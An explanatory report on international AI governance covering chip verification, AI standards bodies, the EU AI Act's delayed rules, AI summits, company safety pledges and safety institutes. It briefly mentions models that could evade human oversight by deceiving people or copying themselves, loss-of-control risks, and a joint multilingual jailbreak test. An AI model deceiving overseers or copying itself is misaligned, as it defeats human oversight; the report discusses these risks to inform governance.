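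If one side found a breach, it could eventually halt the other's chips remotely. Kokotajlo also wants both countries to destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapses. Otherwise, they would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped, and in Gan's model that growth shortens the response window. But a government could also use a remote switch as a weapon in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In a deal between two countries, the cheating country could then veto enforcement unless others had a vote.

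The hardware would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Politics is a bigger obstacle. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't give each side a reason to keep this particular bargain. He cites the plan's own estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, when the scenario requires it to last about eleven.

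*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a stricter draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while keeping current AI applications available. It would limit the number of operations in a training run, track chips and restrict dangerous research. The training limit would be easier to check than Plan A's rising ceiling, because inspectors would have fewer permitted large runs to distinguish from forbidden ones. Inspectors would have more trouble checking the limits on research, since a few people can work out a new algorithm with a whiteboard and a small computer.

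### Better algorithms and lost secrets

A limit on compute restrains AI only as long as powerful models need a lot of compute. Suppose that every year, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given model. After six years, a hidden 1.5 percent of today's chips could do roughly what all of today's chips can do now. The decade of safety promised under Plan A therefore depends on slowing improvements in algorithms as well as tracking chips.

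A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A fails here because it lets researchers publish their discoveries, and called for legal penalties on spreading them. The project replied that the plan is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so limits on big experiments would slow it too. Nobody has established that figure. If small experiments are enough to find a much more efficient method, both governments could run dangerous systems in secret, even if they had agreed to keep the method from everyone else.

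AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of Plan A that limited the total stock of compute would be easier to enforce. It would also leave less unused capacity for a new race if the deal failed, but fewer chips would be available for other uses of AI. Under either version, negotiators would have to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, which gives each side regular opportunities to reopen the deal.

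The other main objection is that inspectors would steal secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large computing projects and use technology that keeps models, data and code confidential. Showing a verifier only totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, would reveal the least, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are not enough to rule out covert development. The verifier therefore has to examine individual tasks, and keeping secrets safe depends on sealed facilities that nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

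Plan A deals with much of this problem by making AI research public, so rivals would have no research secrets to steal. Customers' conversations would stay private. But the leading country would have to give away its methods, and a covert project could read them too. Plan A argues that the open projects would still stay ahead, because knowledge would spread to a hidden site but compute would not. It also lists "filtered transparency" as a variant that governments might accept more easily.

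### Which rules inspectors can check now

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Two governments willing to open their data centres could therefore verify more today than two that insist on keeping everything confidential.

| Rule | Can a verifier check it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and the chips in them | Yes, with visits and cameras |
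| Keep declared chips where they are | Yes, with the same access |
| Train nothing above a set size in a declared data centre | Partly. Link limits and open records help, but private checks that could withstand a state need more work |
| Release only models that have passed agreed tests | Partly. Basic tools can show that the tested model is the released one, but current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
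| Keep no hidden AI chips | Only within a margin, using sales records, informants and intelligence |
| Do no research on certain algorithms | Not reliably |
| Keep certain AI out of weapons or mobile devices | Not reliably |

The last row is based on *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which finds that AI in weapons and mobile devices is especially hard to verify. These systems are small and numerous, and inspecting a weapon exposes more than its software.

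A rule can also be easy to check but fail to achieve its purpose. An inspector may be able to prove that a company stayed below a limit on training compute, but Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to show that models below the limit are safe. Testing the models themselves would assess safety more directly, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science behind those tests is at an early stage.

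## How technical standards bodies work and what their AI standards have changed

Two governments that want to limit AI have to agree on what to measure and how to test it. Technical standards bodies routinely settle such questions for products like shipping containers. Since 2018 they have also had an international committee for AI, on which American and Chinese experts work together.

### One AI standard from proposal to publication

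The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produced about 85 percent of international product standards as of 2010, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). Their joint committee for AI, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. It has an American chair, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. By then the committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

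The members are national standards bodies. Some, like the American one, are private organisations, while China's is part of the state. Each usually has a "mirror committee" that reads the drafts, collects comments from local companies and experts, and decides how the country will vote.

Under ISO's published rules, a new standard begins with a three-month vote. A majority of the committee's participating members must approve the proposal, and at least five must nominate experts to work on it. By September 2020, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had listed the future ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, among the new projects in its *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020).

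A working group then writes the text. Its members act as independent experts, not as delegates of their countries, and they revise the draft until they agree on it. The national bodies then comment on it, also aiming for consensus. ISO uses "consensus" to mean that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point, so it doesn't require unanimity. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) passed a resolution on a proposed machine-learning project even though the United States objected and Brazil abstained.

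After the committee has agreed on a text, all ISO members can vote on it and gather public comments. The British deadline for comments on ISO/IEC 42001 was 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The final vote uses the same thresholds and, for ISO/IEC 42001, ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

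These thresholds make it hard for one country to control the result. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, it would take 13 negative votes to block a draft. Neither the United States nor China could block a draft alone or push one through against broad opposition.

The process is slow. ISO/IEC 42001 took at least 39 months. SC 42 took up the project shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT came out about a month before the British comment period closed, and the standard appeared nine months after GPT-4. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) gives 18, 24 or 36 months as the usual time for an ISO standard. Some of the 50 experts on AI standards interviewed for the paper said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. ISO and IEC have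 faster procedures, but these involve less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and assess the impact of its AI systems. It also has to keep records, audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists controls for the organisation to consider.

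ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) leaves most substantive decisions to the organisation that adopts it. Its introduction mentions the need to balance governance and innovation, and states that the document avoids specific guidance on management processes. Nothing in the standard's scope limits how capable a model may be, how much compute a developer may use or how quickly it may release the next model. A company could identify a danger, record it, decide that its safeguards are good enough, launch the model and still meet the standard.

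Independent auditors can certify that an organisation complies, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The auditors certify the organisation's management system, not the safety of any particular model. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought it made more sense to certify the system, because language models change so often that a certificate for one might soon be worthless.

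ISO/IEC 42001 could still restrain companies by requiring extra safety work. A company that had never assessed the impact of its products would have to start. But a company that already did so might only be paying an auditor to confirm it. As with arms control treaties that require little change, a high rate of compliance would then be weak evidence of restraint.

SC 42's other publications include a vocabulary of AI, guidance on risk management and methods for treating unwanted bias, none of which limits capability. The 2025 business plan describes the committee's approach as speeding up adoption of AI while making it responsible. One working group has projects on training models more efficiently and making them smaller, which could help developers go faster. The same group lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its plans for five or more years ahead, so 2030 at the earliest. In the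 scenario behind Plan A, the United States and China have already made their deal by then.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards, mostly about networks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) lists two examples, Y.3172, which describes how to build machine learning into 5G networks, and Y.3173, which describes how to measure how "intelligent" a network is. Both have even less to do with frontier models than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

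### How a voluntary standard gains force

By themselves, ISO and ITU standards are voluntary. Companies follow some of them because their products have to work with other companies' products. AI models mostly don't need to work with each other, so a developer that ignores an AI standard can still sell its product. According to Roberts and Ziosi, this is one reason OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies are largely absent from the standards committees.

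Standards meant to make AI safer need outside pressure, which a government can supply by writing a standard into law. The law can require companies to comply, or treat compliance as evidence that they have met a broader legal duty. On the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC asked reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations might one day refer to the standard.

Customers such as government departments and large companies can also apply pressure by refusing to buy from suppliers without a certificate. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have changed the practices of a whole supply chain this way. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for advanced AI, because a small number of developers sell to customers in every sector and no group of buyers has comparable power over them.

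In China, voluntary standards can become requirements in practice. In October 2025, the national standards body published GB/T 46347, a voluntary framework for grading how well organisations manage AI risks. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports plans to trial it in sectors including finance and the defence industry. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, expects state-linked and large private companies to start asking their business partners for an assessment. That would put commercial pressure on organisations to follow the framework without a new law. However, this framework too covers how an organisation manages risk, not how powerful its AI is.

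International trade law also favours common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, to stop governments from using peculiar national rules to keep out foreign goods. But a government can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, and the agreement lists national security as one. Roberts and Ziosi note that rules diverge in practice because the exceptions are so broad.

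The trade agreement is a weak tool for restraining an AI race and could even make restraint harder. It discourages governments from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade but doesn't require them to regulate dangerous products. A country might have to justify to its trading partners any limits stricter than an international standard, but it wouldn't have to justify having no limits.

The system can also be abused. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) describes how China can get the ITU, whose procedures are weaker than ISO's, to approve a domestic standard, and then require foreign companies to follow it as an "international" standard.

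Few organisations seem to have adopted the AI standards so far. Roberts and Ziosi found that ISO/IEC 42001 was beginning to spread, with Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys among its users, but their interviewees described such adoption as an exception. Many companies felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents from industry groups and government institutes. The ITU's 2025 report also describes adoption as the exception, but it cites Roberts and Ziosi, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding. Better evidence is hard to get because no public dataset shows who uses which standard.

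### Who influences the committees

American and European politicians have worried for several years that China is taking over standards bodies. To test this, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research group, compiled more than two decades of records on ISO and IEC. It found that China had become the most active participant across the two organisations and that its leadership posts had increased 5- to 17-fold, while American leadership had levelled off or declined.

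The centre then compared the posts with several measures of national innovation. China's rise mostly tracked the growth of its economy and innovation, while European countries held more posts than their innovation would predict. The centre concluded that capture of the organisations was not yet apparent but could happen later. The comparison can show whether China's share of posts is larger than expected, but not how Chinese officials use those posts.

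Sheehan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, looked at conduct more directly by reading 15 responses from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a US government request for information about Chinese influence. One response described an instance of undue influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed. Standards professionals told them in private that manipulation was rare. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative, partly because companies may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington.

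Attempts to manipulate standards would often fail because a country has to get a bad standard past a committee that works by consensus, then persuade companies to use it. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, as many have done with the ITU's. They lose that option once a government makes the standard compulsory, so tying standards to law makes controlling a committee more valuable.

More recent figures show that China has continued to gain ground. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, counted participation across all ISO technical committees in March 2025. A secretariat is the more influential position because it helps set the committee's agenda.

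| Country | Committees it takes part in | Secretariats it holds |
|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |

According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, China ranked third in committee participation in 2021, with 668 committees, and sixth in secretariats, with 69. In 2025 it ranked first in participation and third in secretariats, but it holds only two-thirds as many secretariats as Germany.

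European and other participants also told Clingendael's researchers that countries sometimes align their votes, which the rules forbid, and that China can sometimes persuade others to vote with it. Governments in China pay companies for their work on standards, which leads to so many proposals that committees can slow down. Sheehan and Feldgoise had noticed the same effect at the ITU, where it led some American companies to withdraw.

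These figures cover everything from screws to software, so they are of little use for judging AI in particular. The United States holds the chair and the secretariat of SC 42. Chinese companies are active there too, and Huawei reported on the committee's progress to a meeting of Chinese officials and companies in April 2026. But a seat on a committee is a poor measure of who writes the text. Roberts and Ziosi point out that for many standards bodies, the public cannot find out which organisations proposed a standard or helped draft it.

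The interviews suggest that large technology companies may matter as much as governments. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society volunteers who struggle to find five. An international company can also influence more than one country's vote by placing experts on several national committees. Countries in the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain. The contest between Washington and Beijing is only part of what happens in these committees. Some of the leading AI companies barely take part.

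### The European Union's missing standards

The European Union has gone furthest in tying AI law to standards. Its AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed in law to comply with the duties the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to work out for themselves what the law requires.

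The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. JTC 21 was due to deliver the standards in 2025, which would have given companies about a year to prepare, but it missed the deadline.

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the organisations would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. The new target was the end of 2026, which was after the rules were supposed to apply.

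On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the rules. The original plan, described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), was for them to start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Industry groups generally welcomed a delay, and two telecommunications associations wanted to wait a full year after the standards were ready. Consumer and civil society groups objected.

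The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, signed the final law on 8 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules would originally have applied.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the missing standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, four days after the postponement became law. It covers quality management for providers of AI systems, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that it went through a formal vote. At that time, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. EN 18286 became a harmonised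 standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The postponement had other causes besides late standards. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cite member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the AI Act required. Many politicians also wanted to reduce the regulatory burden to improve competitiveness. But the missing standards gave them a strong practical argument, since it is hard to defend fining companies for breaking rules that have not been fully explained.

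The case shows a weakness in tying law to standards. Lawmakers can set a deadline for companies, but they have much less control over when a committee of volunteers and company experts will agree. Companies that would benefit from a delay have a reason to stall, and they can sit on that committee. The European delay has more innocent explanations too, such as the number of participants and the lack of settled methods for an unfamiliar technology.

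Governments still have reasons to use standards in AI law. Officials would have struggled to write the same detail faster, and companies need to know how an inspector will judge them. A safer design would have a fallback ready. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards don't arrive, and it could prepare these while the standards are still being written. Lawmakers could also start simpler duties, such as keeping records, on time and postpone only those that depend on a missing test method.

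If the limits in a future agreement on frontier AI depended on a measurement standard that took three years to write, the most dangerous systems might arrive before the standard was finished. A rival that wanted more time could also slow the standards committee down without openly breaking the agreement.

The European postponement probably had little effect on frontier AI, because the high-risk rules concern how companies build and use AI in sensitive settings. The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and rely on a code of practice.

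### Building trust, or competing by other means

Standards committees can bring rivals together even when their governments are on bad terms. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, lists the United States, China and Russia among the participating members for its meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. The experts discuss definitions and test methods, which they can agree on without settling who should lead the world in AI. They also get to know each other, which could help if their governments ever needed technical advice on an agreement.

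Europe and China have been building this kind of contact. In July 2026, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at a forum on AI standards in Shanghai. CEN-CENELEC reports that the European side talked with two Chinese standards organisations about how each side regulates AI, where their approaches complement each other and how they might cooperate on testing. One stated aim was to support trust.

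Chinese and European AI standards already overlap to some extent. China's GB/T 46347 draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management that Europe adopted in 2024. SESEC thinks a company could therefore build one risk management process for both markets. Shared methods would also help governments interpret each other's reports. For instance, if a Chinese laboratory told a foreign government it had assessed a certain risk, officials there would have a better idea of what it had done.

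This builds only limited trust. A common method for managing risk doesn't show whether a rival has secretly trained a more powerful model, so it does little to relieve the fear that drives a race. The exchanges in Shanghai were between Europe and China, not the United States and China. Hallensleben's speech was also partly about business, since he presented standards as a source of competitiveness and innovation.

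Rivalry over standards is clearer when money or industrial strength depends on them. A company whose patented technology becomes part of a global standard gets a head start and can collect royalties. Clingendael quotes a Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and "first tier companies make standards". Western governments have also become more strategic about standards. In 2023, Australia, India, Japan and the United States agreed that standards for critical technologies should reflect their "shared democratic values".

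The Chinese meeting in April 2026 also had a competitive purpose. Officials from three government ministries and agencies met companies such as Huawei and Alibaba to discuss the difficulties Chinese AI companies face abroad. They concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets.

A week later, two Chinese working groups reviewed ten draft standards for AI chips and computing. One describes how to train a model on a cluster that combines AI chips from different manufacturers. This standard might speed up the race, because it could help a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough of any one chip. But such standards are far from certain to succeed. Another draft, for a common way to program different kinds of chips, received overwhelmingly negative feedback because it required more than many major chip producers could do.

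Each account is right about a different kind of standard. Rivals give up little by cooperating on a shared vocabulary or a management method, because neither earns anyone royalties. Standards for chips and telecommunications affect who sells equipment to whom, so governments fight harder over them. This is encouraging for cooperation on safety methods, but it also means rivals agree most easily on standards that barely affect the race.

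American and European standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that banning Chinese participation would probably destroy the international standards system. Sheehan and Feldgoise recommend watching for abuses and helping more Americans take part. The United States Studies Centre similarly suggests tax credits for companies that send experts, along with clearer instructions on what those experts may discuss when a technology has military uses.

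### Whether any standard has slowed frontier development

There is no good evidence that a technical standard has slowed the development of frontier models. The international AI standards don't limit capability or compute, and several leading developers take little part in writing them. ISO/IEC 42001 may have led some companies to do more safety work, but nobody has compared companies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, which would be difficult without public data on adoption. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard for less than two months, and the duties it supports don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

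Standards have probably not accelerated frontier development much either, because the committees' slowness limits both the harm and the good they can do. Work on training efficiency and on combining different chips could speed up development, but developers usually solve such problems themselves long before a committee publishes anything.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies such as ISO and IEC should concentrate on established problems and general management practices rather than try to "standardise the frontier". These bodies would leave detailed, fast-changing tests to industry groups and government safety institutes, and could then refer to those tests in their own standards. The argument rests on a case study of fairness in language models, where countries disagree about values as well as methods. One interviewee noted that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination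 would be illegal to use in Britain. Measuring the compute in a training run involves less moral disagreement, so a committee might find it easier to standardise.

It makes sense for standards bodies to leave the tests for dangerous capabilities to a faster body, because such tests can become outdated within months. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves with international risk management standards, and finds ways each could strengthen the other. For example, a standard could require every developer to define in advance which test results would stop a release, while a faster body kept the tests up to date.

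Even a good standard would restrain developers only if somebody enforced it, as port officials enforced the ballast-tank rule for oil tankers. An AI standard would need a requirement that inspectors can check and a government willing to keep a model off the market. SC 42 has begun a series of standards on testing AI systems and a project on reporting AI incidents, which could supply some of the methods.

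## What summits, safety institutes and the United Nations have changed

Political leaders can agree on a text much faster than a standards committee can. Governments have held four large AI summits since November 2023, and a smaller group signed another declaration in November 2026. Almost everything they signed is non-binding, so it matters only if someone acted differently afterwards.

### Four summits

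Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies to deal with them. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but did not agree to slow AI development.

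Governments went further at Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to develop common thresholds for the capabilities at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but China is not listed as a signatory.

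The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contains no shared thresholds, which would have been the closest thing to a common limit in the summit series. Its priorities, as the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) shows, were the public interest and the gap between countries with and without digital technology. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that groups presenting on security threats and company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

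The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, which China signed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the British government found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Stronger language on security might have won over Britain but would not have dealt with the American objection to multilateralism.

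All three governments signed the declaration at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access, training and scientific cooperation. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The embassy's copy lists 89 endorsements, and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later reported 91.

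| Event | Governments that signed the main text | Notable absences | What companies pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | No joint pledge in the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, United Kingdom | The Seoul frameworks fell due |
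| Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None among the leading AI powers | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries | United States, China | Outside testing, incident warnings, shutdown mechanisms |

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and Delhi while the safety commitments weakened. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since states join more readily when a text requires little of them. The United States probably signed at Delhi more because the text was weaker than because its policy had changed. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios used the summit to reject centralised oversight and urge other countries to build on American technology.

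The company pledges made in Delhi also left out the main dangers. Developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but neither appeared in the official outcome.

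Investment became a larger part of each summit. At Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund. At Delhi, an Indian minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. These announcements fit Csernatoni's warning about summit pageantry, but they don't show that the summits sped up AI. Data centres need land, electricity and customers, so companies had probably planned much of this spending already and waited for the summits to announce it.

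### Whether companies kept their promises

The most demanding commitment of the series came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable
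- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a framework describing all this before the Paris summit

The fourth promise could make a developer forgo a capability. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. Sixteen companies had signed at Seoul and others had joined later, so at least four signatories had not published one. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median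 was 18 percent.

A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the 12 had committed to would score 54 percent overall.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on whether aviation is a fair model for AI. Companies could triple the typical score by copying promises their competitors had already made.

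The frameworks are weakest on the points that matter most in a race. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if a competitor lowers its standards, they can follow without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

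These scores measure what companies promised in writing. A company may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring what companies actually did. They studied eight promises companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. Most of these promises reappear in the Seoul text, in which companies affirm that they will test models for severe threats, share information and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

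The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Protection of model weights scored lowest, at 17 percent on average, and 11 companies scored zero. This is worrying for any agreement on frontier AI, because a rival could steal a model instead of training one. But companies got no credit for precautions they kept secret, and secrecy makes some sense for security. Some of the 11, such as the data-labelling company Scale AI, also had little reason to guard models of their own.

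Early signatories scored better. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60 percent. They are also among the largest AI companies, with more staff to test models and write reports, so it is hard to tell how much of their scores is due to the pledge.

Neither study measured whether a company delayed or withheld a model because of its pledge, or compared signatories with similar companies that had never signed. OpenAI says it published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, after the Bletchley summit. But Anthropic had released a similar policy in September 2023, before the summit. Companies were already moving in this direction, and the Seoul summit may have had more effect on companies that adopted such policies later than on the first to do so.

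The Seoul pledge may matter most through laws that build on it. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework. Developers can also use their frameworks to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove, and the threat of a fine might lead a company to promise less.

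### The Paris Call

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that countries needed an international forum to draw up limits for AI, according to Newsday (2026). Macron continued those conversations on 9 November at a meeting of about 50 participants, some of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies that signed as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profits, including SaferAI, also signed. Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their governments is among the listed signatories.

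ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, and governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose known risks, build ways to shut down their models and let qualified outsiders test them.

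This is much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the Delhi declaration, and in some ways more specific. But the French announcement contains neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

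Han and colleagues' race model gives a more specific reason for doubt. Pledges worked in the model when they were conditional on the rival's pledge and backed by a penalty, and the Paris Call meets neither condition. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. The promise OpenAI and Anthropic made therefore doesn't bind some of their strongest competitors.

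Some of the commitments could still help with a later agreement. Whistleblower channels are one of the few verification tools that need no new technology, and a common format for reporting incidents would make warnings from different countries easier to compare. Public reporting of capabilities may lead close rivals to take less care once they know how close they are, but this effect is probably small because leading developers already publish test results when they release models.

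### How the safety institutes work together

Most of the people who can run the tests that a common evaluation framework needs work in safety institutes. Britain and the United States set up the first of these around the time of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, eleven governments agreed that their institutes would share information and research, as The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reported. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were then Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

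The network's members agree on test methods, divide up the work and compare results, but the network has no power over developers. Each institute deals with companies under its own country's laws, and in most cases it can test a model before release only if the developer lets it.

Governments have since moved away from the word "safety". In 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower purpose, developing reliable ways to test AI. That is easier to defend within governments where "safety" has come to mean regulation, and the change may have helped to keep the United States involved. But the change also makes it less clear what members should do when a test shows that a model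 is dangerous.

In one joint test, the network examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute led the test, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers and an AI model both evaluated the answers.

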